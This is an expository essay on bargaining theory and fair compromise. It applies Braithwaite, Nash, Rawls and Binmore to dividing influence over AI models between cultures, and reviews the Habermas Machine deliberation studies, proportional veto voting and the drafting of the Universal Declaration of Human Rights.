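The numbers come from choices between gambles. Luke's 4 for an evening of Matthew's trumpet is halfway between his worst score, 1, and his best, 7. He would therefore be equally happy with the trumpet and with a coin toss between playing alone and both men playing at once. Each man's scale has its own units, so Matthew's 10 need not be a greater pleasure than Luke's 7.

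Both men like playing alone best and listening to the other second best. But Luke least likes evenings when both play, and Matthew least likes evenings when neither does.

Each man could be cautious and guarantee himself as much as possible, or he could hold his neighbour down to as little as possible. To compare the two scales, Braithwaite assumed that switching from caution to holding the neighbour down, while the neighbour stays cautious, benefits both men equally. On this assumption, four of Luke's units are worth five of Matthew's.

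The solution then starts from what the men can do to each other without cooperating. Each man's strongest threat is to play every evening. If both do so, Luke gets 1/4 = 0.25 in the common units and Matthew gets 2/5 = 0.40, which puts Matthew ahead by 0.15. Braithwaite's fair division makes both men as well off as possible while preserving that lead. If Matthew plays alone on a share p of the evenings and Luke plays alone on the rest, then:

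Luke's satisfaction = 1.75 − 0.75p  
Matthew's satisfaction = 0.60 + 1.40p  
Matthew's lead = 2.15p − 1.15 = 0.15, so p = 26/43

Matthew therefore gets 26 evenings out of every 43, and Luke gets 17.

Matthew gets more because he minds the noise less. Suppose instead that a landlord would lock up both instruments if the men failed to agree. Silence is worth 0.50 to Luke and 0.20 to Matthew, so Luke now leads by 0.30. The same calculation then gives Luke 26 evenings and Matthew 17, even though neither man's preferences have changed.

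Suppes (1958), in a review of *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*, welcomed the use of mathematics on a moral problem but doubted the common unit. Braithwaite defended that unit mostly with arguments about the geometry of a parabola, and Suppes didn't think two quarrelling neighbours would accept an arbitrator's advice on that basis. The choice of unit affects the result. Another natural way to compare the two men is to count each man's worst evening as 0 and his best as 1, which gives Matthew 16 evenings out of 23, or about 70% instead of 60%.

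### Nash's bargaining problem

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics*, Braithwaite thought that many questions about distributive justice have the same structure as a problem John Nash analysed in 1950. Two parties, A and B, face a set of possible agreements, each of which gives them payoffs u_A and u_B. If they fail to agree, they get d_A and d_B, the disagreement point. Nash asked which agreement they should choose, and set four conditions for an acceptable answer.

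1. Efficiency: no other agreement would make one party better off without making the other worse off.
2. Symmetry: if the parties are in interchangeable positions, they get the same.
3. Independence of scale: measuring a party's satisfaction in different units, or from a different zero, does not change the agreement.
4. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some options disappear that the parties would not have chosen anyway, the agreement stays the same.

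Only one rule meets all four, the Nash bargaining solution. It picks the agreement with the largest value of

(u_A − d_A) × (u_B − d_B)

To prove this, we rescale both parties' units so that the agreement with the largest product gives each of them a gain of 1. In every other possible agreement, the two gains then add up to at most 2, since otherwise the parties could mix the two agreements and get a larger product. Next, we add imaginary options so that the parties can reach every pair of gains that adds up to 2 or less. This larger problem is symmetric, so the first two conditions give each party 1. The fourth condition ensures that removing the imaginary options doesn't change the answer, and the third ensures that restoring the original units doesn't either.

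The third condition makes the rule attractive for bargains between cultures. Doubling A's units doubles every product and leaves their order unchanged, so the rule doesn't need Braithwaite's disputed common unit, and nobody has to decide how much of A's satisfaction equals how much of B's.

This has a drawback, though. When applied to the musicians, with noise as the disagreement point, Nash's rule gives Matthew 13 evenings out of 14. Luke hates the noise so much that he gets half of his greatest possible gain even if Matthew plays every night, whereas Matthew gets only an eighth of his if Luke plays every night. The product of their gains is therefore largest when Matthew plays nearly all the time.

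Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed an alternative in 1975. They objected that, under Nash's rule, better options for a party don't always bring it a better result. Their solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Suppose A and B can split ten units of gain in any way, and both rules give them five each. If something now prevents B from ever gaining more than five, Nash's rule still gives five each, because the parties would not have chosen the lost options. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives A about 6.7 and B about 3.3, because the most B could gain has halved. A defender of Nash can reply that B was never going to get ten, so losing that possibility shouldn't reduce its share.

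Matthew's share of the evenings under each rule depends on what happens if the men fail to agree:

| Rule | Failure means noise | Failure means silence |
|---|---|---|
| Braithwaite | 60% | 40% |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 64% | 56% |
| Nash | 93% | 69% |

Serious arguments support all three rules, yet Matthew's share ranges from 40% to 93%. Under each rule, he does better when failure to agree means both musicians play at once.

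### Rawls's objection to threat advantage

John Rawls thought this dependence on threats disqualified the whole approach as an account of fairness. In a footnote to his article *Justice as Fairness* (1958), he changed the instruments. Suppose Matthew plays the drums and Luke plays violin sonatas, and Matthew doesn't care whether Luke is playing too. On Braithwaite's analysis, it would then be fair for Matthew to play whenever he liked. Rawls concluded that something had clearly gone wrong, and that "to each according to his threat advantage" is hardly a principle of fairness. He did not object to game theory as mathematics or as a description of how rational egoists behave.

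Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, repeats the example and adds a reason. Trial by combat also settles disputes and ranks competing claims, but people adopt principles of justice to avoid deciding matters by force and cunning. A ranking of claims should depend on relevant facts about people, which do not include their capacity to intimidate one another. In Rawls's view, Braithwaite's analysis lacks a morally acceptable starting point for the bargain.

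Rawls's remedy is the veil of ignorance, one of the three routes to fair principles that Gabriel considers for AI. The parties choose principles without knowing their class, their talents, their attitude to risk or which generation they belong to, though they do know general facts about economics, politics and psychology. Nobody can bargain in the usual sense, because nobody knows which terms would be better for him and so worth holding out for. Since everyone has the same information and reasons in the same way, one person's choice can stand for everyone's.

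In Rawls's 1958 article, the parties knew who they were but had to commit in advance to principles that would bind them in unknown future cases, much as if an enemy were going to assign them their place. Rawls also had to assume that they were equal enough in power for none to dominate the others. The veil of ignorance blocks the use of power more directly, because people who don't know their own strength can't exploit it.

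Luke and Matthew would choose a rule behind the veil of ignorance without knowing which of them had the louder instrument or the greater tolerance for noise. They might well settle on alternate evenings.

People from different cultures would have to forget much more than the two musicians. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains, the parties don't know their own conceptions of the good, meaning their ideas of what makes a life worth living. Luke can fairly easily imagine preferring jazz. A woman who believes that God commands children to obey their parents would have to set that belief aside, even though the dispute is about that belief. She could reasonably ask why a principle she would choose without her faith should bind her once she has it back. The best answer is probably that the veil only requires her to stop using her belief as a reason for ruling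 other people, not to give it up. But if her culture treats authority over one's children as part of the belief, this answer won't satisfy her.

### Whether an agreement can ignore bargaining power

Some philosophers see morality as a system of rules that benefits everyone who follows it. For them, an agreement that ignores bargaining power has a practical defect, because the stronger party may have no reason to keep it.

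David Gauthier developed this view most fully in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he tried to show both what rational people would agree to and why they would then keep the agreement. He argued that people do better over a lifetime if they are disposed to cooperate with others who cooperate, even on occasions when they would gain more by cheating. This reason for keeping an agreement is weaker if the agreement leaves someone worse off than they would be without it.

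The economist Ken Binmore goes further in *The Origins of Fair Play* (2007), arguing that fairness evolved as a way of balancing power rather than as a substitute for it. His main evidence comes from hunter-gatherer societies that survived into the twentieth century. Anthropologists found that these societies shared food, especially meat, very equally, but their members weren't especially generous. They hoarded food when they thought they could get away with it, and mostly complied because the others would punish them if they didn't. Binmore (2006) observes that status also affects what people accept as fair, and gives the example of a poor relation at an eighteenth-century dinner table who took too much of his favourite dish.

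Binmore thinks everyday fairness works rather like the veil of ignorance, as when two drivers decide without discussion who gives way. In his theory, though, people use the veil to choose among arrangements they could already sustain, and it can't make powerful people keep to an arrangement they would rather abandon.

This is convincing as a prediction about which agreements last, but less so as an account of what is fair. The poor relation's small portion was customary and enforceable, yet it could still have been unjust. Rawls accepts part of the practical point, because he considers it a weakness in a conception of justice if people living under it would not come to want to act on it. The hunter-gatherers are a more hopeful example than they first appear, because many weaker people acting together could make a stronger one share. Minority cultures might likewise gain bargaining power by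 negotiating jointly.

Binmore himself limits the theory's scope. He says the human sense of fairness did not evolve for problems on the scale of a nation state, and he suspects that societies since the invention of farming share no universal principles. If he is right, cultures negotiating over a global AI system can't count on a common instinct about what division is fair.

### One issue divided between two cultures

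Suppose cultures A and B share influence over an AI model's advice on family life, and A has 90% of the people. A gets a share x of the influence, B gets 1 − x, and each culture's satisfaction equals its share. Three common rules for dividing the influence fairly give three different values of x.

Total satisfaction is 0.9x + 0.1(1 − x), which equals 0.1 + 0.8x. This is largest when x = 1, so A gets all the influence and B gets none. Any influence moved from B to A adds nine times as much satisfaction as it removes. The smaller culture did keep some influence when the same method of counting people was used to average two positions on a scale of parental authority.

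Multiplying the shares instead, with population as the weight, maximises x^0.9 × (1 − x)^0.1 and gives x = 0.9, so influence matches population. The worst-off rule, which makes the smaller share as large as possible, gives x = 0.5 whatever the populations are.

Now give the two cultures equal weight. The sum of the shares is always 1, so adding up no longer favours any answer. The product depends on what happens without an agreement. Suppose A would get 0.6 anyway and B would get nothing. Nash's rule then maximises

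(x − 0.6) × (1 − x)

which gives x = 0.8. Each side gains 0.2 over what it would have had, so the gains are perfectly equal, and A ends up with four times as much influence as B.

For any weight w on culture A, the product rule gives x = d_A + w × (1 − d_A − d_B). Each side keeps what it would have had without an agreement, and the two split the rest according to the weights.

| Weight of A | A without agreement | B without agreement | A's share |
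|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.65 |

A developer could honestly call any of these results balanced. To know what "balanced" means, B would have to ask what weights the developer used and what it assumed would happen without an agreement.

The example also illustrates Gauthier and Binmore's worry. The worst-off rule gives A 0.5, but A can get 0.6 by walking away, so people in A have no reason to sign unless they care about fairness for its own sake.

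### The disagreement point when models already favour one side

Nobody can look up the disagreement point for a global AI model. If talks about a shared standard failed, people would presumably go on using existing models, and most of the models researchers have tested already lean towards self-expression values. Users who share those values would lose little. They are in A's position in the example, with 0.6 or more before talks begin.

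If that counts as the starting point, the existing skew becomes a bargaining advantage. Rawls would object to this. *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka, 2025) quotes a passage from his last book on justice in which he says that historical accidents and past advantages should not affect an agreement on basic principles. Setting both fallbacks at zero would follow his advice but ignore the fact that A can walk away.

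It therefore seems best to use the actual fallback to predict what A will accept, but not to judge whether the result is fair. B may have a good reason to accept 0.2 when the alternative is nothing, but that doesn't make 0.2 a fair share, just as a person's willingness to pay a ransom doesn't make it a fair price.

Repeated bargains can make the problem worse. Suppose that after each agreement A could keep its new share without B's cooperation, while B still depends on A's system and would get nothing alone. The first bargain takes A from 0.6 to 0.8, the second to 0.9, and the third to 0.95. Each bargain passes the test of balance because the two sides gain equally over their fallbacks, but the series ends in assimilation, with B's values almost completely gone. This depends on A's fallback rising while B's doesn't, which could happen if, for example, people in B stopped building alternatives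 because the shared system was good enough.

The last row of the table suggests a remedy. If B could build its own modest system, worth 0.3, A's share would fall from 0.80 to 0.65 without B making any new argument about fairness.

The bargaining procedure matters too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a bargain in which one party makes a single offer and the other can only accept or refuse. The first party can keep nearly all the gains, because even a tiny improvement is better for the second than nothing. A company that releases one model worldwide on take-it-or-leave-it terms is in much the same position as the first party.

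### What people choose as the best compromise

Philosophers usually test these rules against their own intuitions about a few cases. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested them against the intuitions of a larger number of people. They asked American adults to imagine that a local health department wanted their views on three proposals that would benefit three groups of equal size by different amounts. The benefits were shorter waits, shorter journeys, cheaper visits or longer lives. Participants had to pick "the best compromise".

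In one scenario, a proposal would save one group $1 per visit and the other two $101 each, while another would save every group $51. The unequal proposal has the larger sum (203 against 153), but the equal one has the larger product (132,651 against 10,201). Choosing the largest sum and choosing the largest product gave different results in only 162 of the 19,657 possible scenarios with benefits of 1, 51 or 101, so the researchers selected scenarios where the two rules disagreed.

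Each of the four conditions had 102 participants. Some participants saw only the numbers. Others also saw a bar chart whose area represented the sum, a three-dimensional chart whose volume represented the product, or both.

People strongly preferred the product to the sum. With numbers alone, 116 of 216 answers (54%) matched the product and 37 (17%) matched the sum, where random guessing would give 33% for each. With the area chart, 76% matched the product and 12% the sum. The area chart result is more impressive because people chose against the sum even though the chart made it easy to see. The answers with numbers alone are less reliable, because even when the same proposal was best by both rules, only 42% of them matched it, compared with 64% to 76% with a chart. In further comparisons, people preferred the product to the worst-off rule and to a version of the sum with a penalty for inequality.

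The researchers gave similar problems to the language models of the time. GPT-4 favoured the product over the sum even more strongly than people did. But when the two rules agreed, it often chose a different proposal, and in most conditions with these payoffs it did no better than chance. So it can't have been following either rule consistently, and its apparent agreement with people in the other cases may have been partly coincidental. It did better when the payoffs varied more widely. Newer models may behave differently.

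The choice of rule can also affect AI systems. Moore and colleagues reanalysed data from Value Kaleidoscope, a system that lists the values for and against an action and adds them up. They found that multiplying the values instead of adding them would have changed the verdict in 1,521 of 98,694 cases, or about 1.5%.

The experiment leaves out most of what makes disputes between cultures difficult. Its groups were the same size, so it can't show what people think a 10% minority should get. They also had the same fallback, so no group had anything like Matthew's advantage. Most importantly, the groups differed in how much they received, not in what they valued, since everyone wanted shorter waits and cheaper visits. In a conflict over marriage, by contrast, one culture may see a daughter's independence as a benefit and the other as a harm. The participants were also outside judges who had nothing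 to lose, and they all lived in one country. Moore and colleagues say that other cultures may prefer other ways of compromising. If so, cultures could disagree about how to settle a dispute as well as about the issue itself.

### Values that people will not trade

All of these rules need numbers for how much each party wants each outcome. *The Calculus of Happiness* (1955), the Spectator's review of Braithwaite's book, questioned these numbers, arguing that Luke and Matthew can't predict their own whims, so an agreement based on today's preferences may not suit them tomorrow. Suppes was more optimistic. He pointed to experiments in which people chose consistently enough, at least in restricted situations, for researchers to assign such numbers.

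A more serious difficulty arises when people refuse to make the comparison. Using the method that gave Luke's scores would mean asking a religious community what chance of abandoning its burial rites it would accept in exchange for better hospitals. The community may answer that it would not accept even the smallest chance, whatever the benefit. If it means this, no ordinary number can represent how much the rites matter to it. Others may say that asking the question shows a misunderstanding, because treating the rites as something to trade already betrays them.

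Nash's rule doesn't require comparing one party's satisfaction with another's, but it does require each party to weigh all of its own values on a single scale. If some of those values are incommensurable, the party has no such scale, and imposing one changes its values before the bargaining begins. Cultures that already think in terms of costs and benefits would find it easier to take part, which is another way a formally neutral procedure can favour one side.

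One reply is that people trade such values all the time without admitting it. A community that calls its burial ground priceless still spends a limited amount on guarding it. This is true, but it doesn't follow that the community would sell the burial ground for enough money, any more than it follows that parents would sell a child because they spend limited amounts on their children's safety.

The better reply is to let each party rule out the outcomes it cannot accept, then use Nash's rule to choose among the rest. The musicians' agreement works a little like this, since they divide the evenings and neither man has to play a mixture of jazz and classical music. Cultures could similarly divide topics or settings, so that each keeps some matters entirely under its own control.

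This allows bargaining without treating everything as tradable, but it gives both sides a reason to exaggerate. In the example where Nash's rule gave A 0.8, B could declare that it would never accept less than 0.3. The rule would then give A 0.7, whether B was defending a sacred value or bluffing. An arbitrator who wants to respect sacred values but resist bluffs has to judge how sincere a culture's commitments are, probably from outside that culture.

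It also fails when the protected values conflict directly. If A rejects any advice that tells a daughter to obey, and B rejects any that tells her to refuse, a shared model that must advise her has no answer that both accept. The parties then return to the disagreement point, where A has 0.6 and B has nothing.

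## The Habermas Machine and the influence of minorities on group statements

When two sides reject each other's proposals, a mediator can sometimes find wording that both will accept. Google DeepMind built a system that tries to do this for small groups. It is called the Habermas Machine after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that people who reason together under ideal conditions will reach agreement. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of the system with 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. These participants could judge for themselves whether a statement represented them, unlike the parties in a negotiation between simulated cultures.

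### How the machine writes a group statement

The participants never talk to one another. Each communicates privately with the system, much as some human mediators meet each party in a separate room. Groups usually had five members and spent about 15 minutes on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

1. Each participant writes a short opinion, usually with reasons.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and writes 16 candidate group statements.
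3. A second, smaller model predicts from each person's opinion how that person would rank the candidates.
4. The software holds a simulated election with the predicted rankings as votes, and keeps the winner. It repeats the process to get a few winning statements.
5. The participants rank these statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks one.
6. Each participant writes a private critique of that statement.
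7. The system writes revised statements in the light of the critiques, and the participants rank those. They finally choose between the best first statement and the best revised one.

The first model was trained on group statements that earlier participants had rated highly, and the second on how earlier participants had ranked statements. The system is therefore designed to produce statements that people endorse, and everyone's ranking counts equally in the election.

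### What the experiments found

To compare the machine with people, the researchers formed 75 groups and made one member of each the mediator. The mediators received some training and a cash bonus for statements that their group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time, a modest lead over mediators who weren't professionals. The machine's statements were longer (126 words against 105), but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

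The critiques made a clearer difference. In the three main samples, participants preferred the revised statement to the first one in 64% to 68% of cases. People might prefer a revised statement just because they have put more work into it, so the researchers ran another experiment in which the system wrote some revisions without seeing the critiques. Participants ranked the revisions that used the critiques higher.

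Groups also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured this by subtracting the percentage of members on the smaller side from the percentage on the larger, so a four-to-one split scores 60 and an even split scores 0. The score rose by about eight points on average. One person changing sides in a group of five usually moves it by 40 points, so the rise is a net change of about one person in every five discussions. In a separate sample, people read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator, and their agreement didn't change. Groups did converge when a human mediator's statement beat the machine's, which suggests that the convergence depends more on mediation than on AI.

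The researchers then held a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to match the British population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and social class. Over three weekly sessions, they discussed nine questions on topics including immigration, Brexit and the minimum wage. The results were similar, although participants did not hear the expert testimony that is normally part of a citizens' assembly.

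### How much of the minority's view reached the statement

Average agreement could rise even if the minority had just given way, so the researchers also measured whose opinions shaped the group statements. They counted people as the minority if their initial rating was on the less common side of neutral. Software used text similarity to place every opinion and statement on a line from "disagree" to "agree". They then calculated which mixture of majority and minority opinions best reproduced the group statement's position on that line.

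Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements. After the critiques, the weight rose to 0.36. If the majority is at 8 on a ten-point scale and the minority at 2, the first statement would be at about 6.3 and the revised one at about 5.8, while the midpoint is 5. The machine thus first gave minorities influence in proportion to their numbers, then moved about a third of the way towards the midpoint.

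This is evidence of minority influence, and it is better than a general similarity score because it specifically measures the difference between yes and no. It is still rough, because the positions that the software assigned to opinions correlated with people's own ratings at 0.64, which leaves more than half of the variation unexplained. The measure also ignores reasons. Someone might oppose assisted dying because they believe life belongs to God, and receive a group statement that recommends caution because doctors make mistakes. The statement would have moved towards that person's position but dropped the value behind it.

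Outside raters found no statistical difference between the machine's statements and those of human mediators in whether they included the minority's view or summarised the opinions fairly. They did judge the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. The extra weight for minorities appeared only after the critiques, which the human mediators did not receive, so nobody knows whether a mediator who read them would have given minorities as much extra weight, or more.

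### Fair compromise or mild assimilation

Despite the shift in the statements towards the minority, participants on balance moved closer to the majority. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of discussions, and the minority grew in 20% to 26%.

These nearly even figures probably understate the pull toward the majority, because a group split four to one has four people who can join the minority and only one who can join the majority. If everyone had the same 10% chance of switching sides, the minority would grow in about 31% of such groups and the majority in about 7%. For the majority to grow more often, people in the minority must have been considerably more likely to switch than people in the majority, unless most of the growth came from people who started out neutral.

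Assimilation is one possible explanation. Another is that the majority sometimes had better arguments and people changed their minds for good reasons. To separate the two, researchers could give the same question to many groups, some of which happen to start with a majority in favour and others with a majority against. If people conform, each group should move towards its own majority, but if arguments persuade them, groups should tend to move in the same direction wherever they started.

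The citizens' assembly came close to this test, because every group discussed the same nine questions. On five of them, opinion shifted in the same direction across the groups. Support for making it easier to enter the country for asylum rose from 39% to 51%, and support for encouraging national pride rose from 42% to 57%. Less than half of the participants held either position at the start, so conformity to a majority can't easily explain the gains. Opinions on Brexit, which were probably firmer, didn't change. The analysis was exploratory, and the result on national pride was statistically weak, but the shifts are evidence against the view that the process merely gets minorities to give in.

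Tessler and colleagues also checked whether groups that saw more majority-leaning statements moved further towards the majority, and found no clear relationship. Participants said they almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view, though a person can assimilate without feeling pressured.

Participants knew that an algorithm wrote the statements, and their trust in it could also have influenced their endorsement. In a letter to *Science*, the journal that published the study, the political philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg argued that people may have trusted the system because they misunderstood how its designers had built it, according to MINT Research's *Letter in Science (2025)*. If people accept a compromise because they think a computer has no opinions, their endorsement is weaker evidence that the compromise is fair. Researchers could test this by showing some groups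 the same statement under a human mediator's name.

Three further kinds of evidence would help. A survey some months later could show whether people in the minority still held their new views. Separate endorsement scores for the minority and the majority would show whether both sides accepted the statement, which an average can conceal. The researchers could also remove one person's opinion, run the system again and see what changes in the text. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) proposes a test of this kind for individual clauses. Removing an opinion measures its influence more directly than checking how similar the text is to it, because a clause can resemble a minority's opinion even if the model would have written the clause without it.

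On present evidence, the group statements are a reasonably fair compromise by the standard of proportional influence. The case that the changes in people's own views were fair is weaker, because the study recorded which way people moved but very little about why.

### How a slight majority can override a minority

The measured weight of 0.36 is an average over many discussions, so it does not guarantee a particular minority any influence on its group's statement. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, trace this weakness to the Schulze method, the voting rule used in the simulated and real elections.

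The Schulze method compares the statements two at a time. If one statement beats every other, it wins. If none does, because A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the method compares the strength of the chains of victories that link them. Three people out of five can therefore always get their shared first choice, however much the other two hate it.

DeepMind's researchers had a good reason to choose the Schulze method: exact duplicates don't affect its outcome. A language model often writes several versions of nearly the same statement. In an ordinary vote, those versions would split their supporters, and a less popular statement could win.

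Chooi and colleagues show how the same property can hurt a minority. Suppose the model writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority, and everyone regards the neutral ones as interchangeable. If 51 of 100 people slightly prefer the insulting statement, it beats each neutral one 51 to 49 and wins, just as it would if there were only one neutral statement.

### A right to block the worst statements

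Their remedy is the proportional veto core, an idea that the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. It gives every group of people the power to block some statements, in proportion to the group's size. A group can block a statement if all its members prefer a large enough set of other statements to it:

share of statements they all prefer > 1 − the group's share of the people

A group with 30% of the people can block a statement if all its members rank more than 70% of the statements above it. The core is the set of statements that no group can block, and it always contains at least one statement when the list is finite.

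Suppose five people discuss whether parents may withdraw their children from some school lessons. The model writes six statements, ranging from A (never) to F (from any lesson). Three people rank them A, B, C, D, E, F, and the other two rank them in the reverse order. Under the Schulze method, A wins because it beats every other statement by three to two.

With the veto, the two people make up 40% of the group, so they need to prefer more than 60% of the six statements, which means at least four. The three people make up 60% of the group, so they need to prefer more than 40%, which means at least three.

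| Statement | Number that the two prefer to it | Number that the three prefer to it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | the two block it |
| B | 4 | 1 | the two block it |
| C | 3 | 2 | nobody can block it |
| D | 2 | 3 | the three block it |
| E | 1 | 4 | the three block it |
| F | 0 | 5 | the three block it |

Only C survives. The group can find it without calculation if each person in turn strikes out the remaining statement they like least. The two remove A and B, and the three remove F, E and D, which leaves C.

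If the six statements are evenly spaced, C is two fifths of the way from A to F, and the minority is two fifths of the group. The veto therefore gives the same result here as influence in proportion to numbers. But the veto protects this minority in this discussion, whereas the Habermas Machine's measured weights describe only what usually happened. The veto would also let two people out of 100 block the insulting statement, since they prefer 99% of the statements to it and blocking requires more than 98%.

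The veto also gives people less reason to exaggerate their objections than a right to rule out anything they call unacceptable would. A group's power to block a statement depends on its size, so exaggerating gains nothing, though people could still misreport their rankings. For the same reason, the veto gives very little protection to a very small minority with a great deal at stake.

A larger problem is that the value of a veto depends on which statements the model writes. Place A at 0 and F at 5, so that C is at 2. Suppose the model's statements are skewed towards the majority, at 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 5. The two people again remove the two statements they like least, the three people remove the three they like least, and the statement at 1 survives. The minority has the same veto as before, but the result is only half as far from the majority's preferred position at 0.

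Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that people would have to broadly accept the source of the statements. One option they suggest is to draw people at random and have the model write a statement from each person's perspective. The pool would then reflect the population if the model can represent each person well. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the original machine had no special mechanism for producing a diverse range of candidate statements and only avoided exact repeats.

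Chooi and colleagues tested how much the voting rule matters by simulating 100 American voters with a language model, which wrote a statement for each voter on topics such as abortion and policing. They applied each rule to only 20 voters and 20 statements, then calculated how far the strongest objecting group among all 100 voters exceeded the threshold for blocking the winner. On abortion, this excess averaged 1.1 percentage points for the Schulze method and less than 0.1 for a veto-based rule. Choosing a statement at random gave 6.1, and choosing the one with the most first-place rankings gave 8.7.

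The Schulze method therefore did much worse than the veto rule, but its winners were still close to acceptable. The danger that Chooi and colleagues identify exists in principle but was small in these simulations. It may be greater when a population splits into two solid blocs, as happens in some cultural conflicts.

The results were more worrying when a GPT model wrote the common-ground statement itself. Given only the topic, abortion, it produced statements that exceeded the threshold by an average of 1.0 point for the mixed population and 27.8 points for a population of conservatives. A random choice among the conservatives' own statements gave 17.5. Adding descriptions of the voters reduced the model's figure to 10.7, while the veto rule stayed near 0.1. The model apparently wrote for a general middle ground that differed from the conservatives' own. A mediator with a Western default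 might make the same error with a group of Nigerians or Indonesians. Even if they all agreed with one another, they could get a statement that most of them would block.

### Whether deliberation should aim at agreement

Some critics think the machine has the wrong aim, which a better voting rule would not fix. Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can help people deliberate, but questions what kind of agreement a "generator of consensus" produces and whether it includes everyone morally. In Zaghouani's summary of the argument, Habermas did not hold that deliberation should be organised to produce consensus, and optimising for it may conflict with people's autonomy in working out their views together.

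Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, similarly objects that the design overrates agreement and reduces people to producing and rating opinions in private. In *Computation and Deliberation* (Communications of the ACM), the technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra asks whether participants came to understand or respect their opponents, or whether the machine just found a "linguistic compromise" that left the tensions in place. The Habermas Machine study didn't measure whether participants' attitudes towards one another changed.

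This objection matters especially for minorities. A group that has lost every vote may still want the record to show that it disagrees and why. A smooth joint statement can leave out the disagreement and the reasons for it, even if it gives the minority's position its full mathematical weight. The minority may also want to argue that the majority has asked the wrong question, and a system that looks for acceptable answers to a fixed question has no obvious way to include that argument.

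The machine's developers, Tessler and colleagues, give a reasonable answer in their 2026 paper. They define common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, without necessarily believing it deeply. A statement can record that the group agrees on X but disagrees on Y, and so set the agenda for a later vote or negotiation. They describe the machine's output as a proposal that people can criticise, change or reject, and they say that AI should not "collapse opinions into a forced perspective". People who disagree with an outcome may also accept it because the process was fair.

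This aim is more attractive than consensus and would suit disputes between cultures better. But it describes what such a machine could do more than what the researchers trained this one to do. The predicted votes favour statements that people will endorse. Both sides might endorse a frank account of their disagreement, but they might also endorse a vague statement that avoids it. The developers warn that, in large groups, optimising for endorsement could produce short, bland statements.

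Zaghouani suggests requiring every candidate statement to include at least one criticism from a minority and a line identifying the unresolved conflict. The system would also calculate an erasure score, which rises when an important criticism has no close match in the text. The score relies on text similarity, so a clause that dismisses a criticism could count as including it. The required line is the better safeguard, because the people who made the criticism can read it and say whether it is accurate.

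### Participants from a single country

Everyone in the experiments lived in the United Kingdom, and the questions concerned British public policy. Tessler and colleagues write that they have no reason to think the results depend on anything distinctive about the country. That may be true of the procedure, but it is a much bigger step to assume that a statement can reconcile value systems as easily as it reconciles opinions on the retirement age.

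The British participants disagreed about policy but mostly shared a language, a legal system and some idea of what a reasonable compromise looks like. The researchers had also screened out questions likely to provoke offensive comments, which probably removed some of the deepest conflicts. Participants didn't have to live by the statements either, so someone could endorse a compromise on childcare in the online study but refuse it as a rule for their own family.

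The model that predicts people's rankings is another obstacle. In 2026, Tessler and colleagues warned that it may be less accurate for people who write most naturally in another language or in non-standard English. If it predicts someone's ranking wrongly, the simulated election counts a vote that the person would not have cast. The researchers suggest letting participants see and correct the predictions, and adjusting the voting rule to give minorities more influence. Someone would still have to decide which minorities should get more influence, and how much.

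For larger groups, the developers propose dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the tables' statements in stages. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 belong to a cultural minority. If the organisers spread them evenly, each table has one, and under a majoritarian rule like Schulze their view could be left out of all 100 statements. If they sit together, they write ten of the 100 statements, and their view at least reaches the next stage in their own words. The seating plan could matter as much to them as the voting rule, and the organisers would normally decide it before anyone had written an opinion.

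## The Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a consensus across cultures

Between 1946 and 1948, delegates to the new United Nations (UN) tried to write one statement of rights for people who had no common language, religion or legal system. The General Assembly adopted the result, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, on 10 December 1948. Its thirty articles include freedom from slavery and torture, freedom of expression, and rights to education and an adequate standard of living. It is not a treaty, so governments could vote for it without taking on legal duties. Many people regard it as the best evidence that very different value systems can agree. Others regard it as a Western document that is universal only in name, and the drafting records contain some evidence for both views.

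### Who took part in the drafting

The great powers did not ask for a declaration of human rights, and the draft UN charter that the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China wrote in 1944 mentioned human rights only once. Much of the pressure to include more on human rights came from the twenty Latin American states, the largest bloc at the founding conference in 1945. They had discussed human rights at inter-American meetings for years (Glendon, 2020).

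The UN then set up a Commission on Human Rights with 18 members. Its officers were Eleanor Roosevelt, the widow of President Franklin Roosevelt; P.C. Chang, a Chinese scholar of theatre; and Charles Malik, a Lebanese philosopher. The UN's history of the Declaration quotes Roosevelt's recollection of an early conversation in which Malik expounded the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas at some length and Chang suggested that the UN's staff spend a few months studying Confucianism. John Humphrey, the Canadian head of the UN's human rights division, wrote the first outline, and the French jurist René Cassin reworked it.

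A committee of eight states prepared the draft: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China, Lebanon, Chile and Australia. Drucker and Odinkalu, in *Seventy-Five Years of the UDHR*, point out that none was from Africa or South Asia. India, Pakistan and Egypt took part at other stages, but peoples under colonial rule never had delegates of their own. The UN grew from 58 members in 1948 to 193 in 2023, and the new members are largely former colonies and smaller states.

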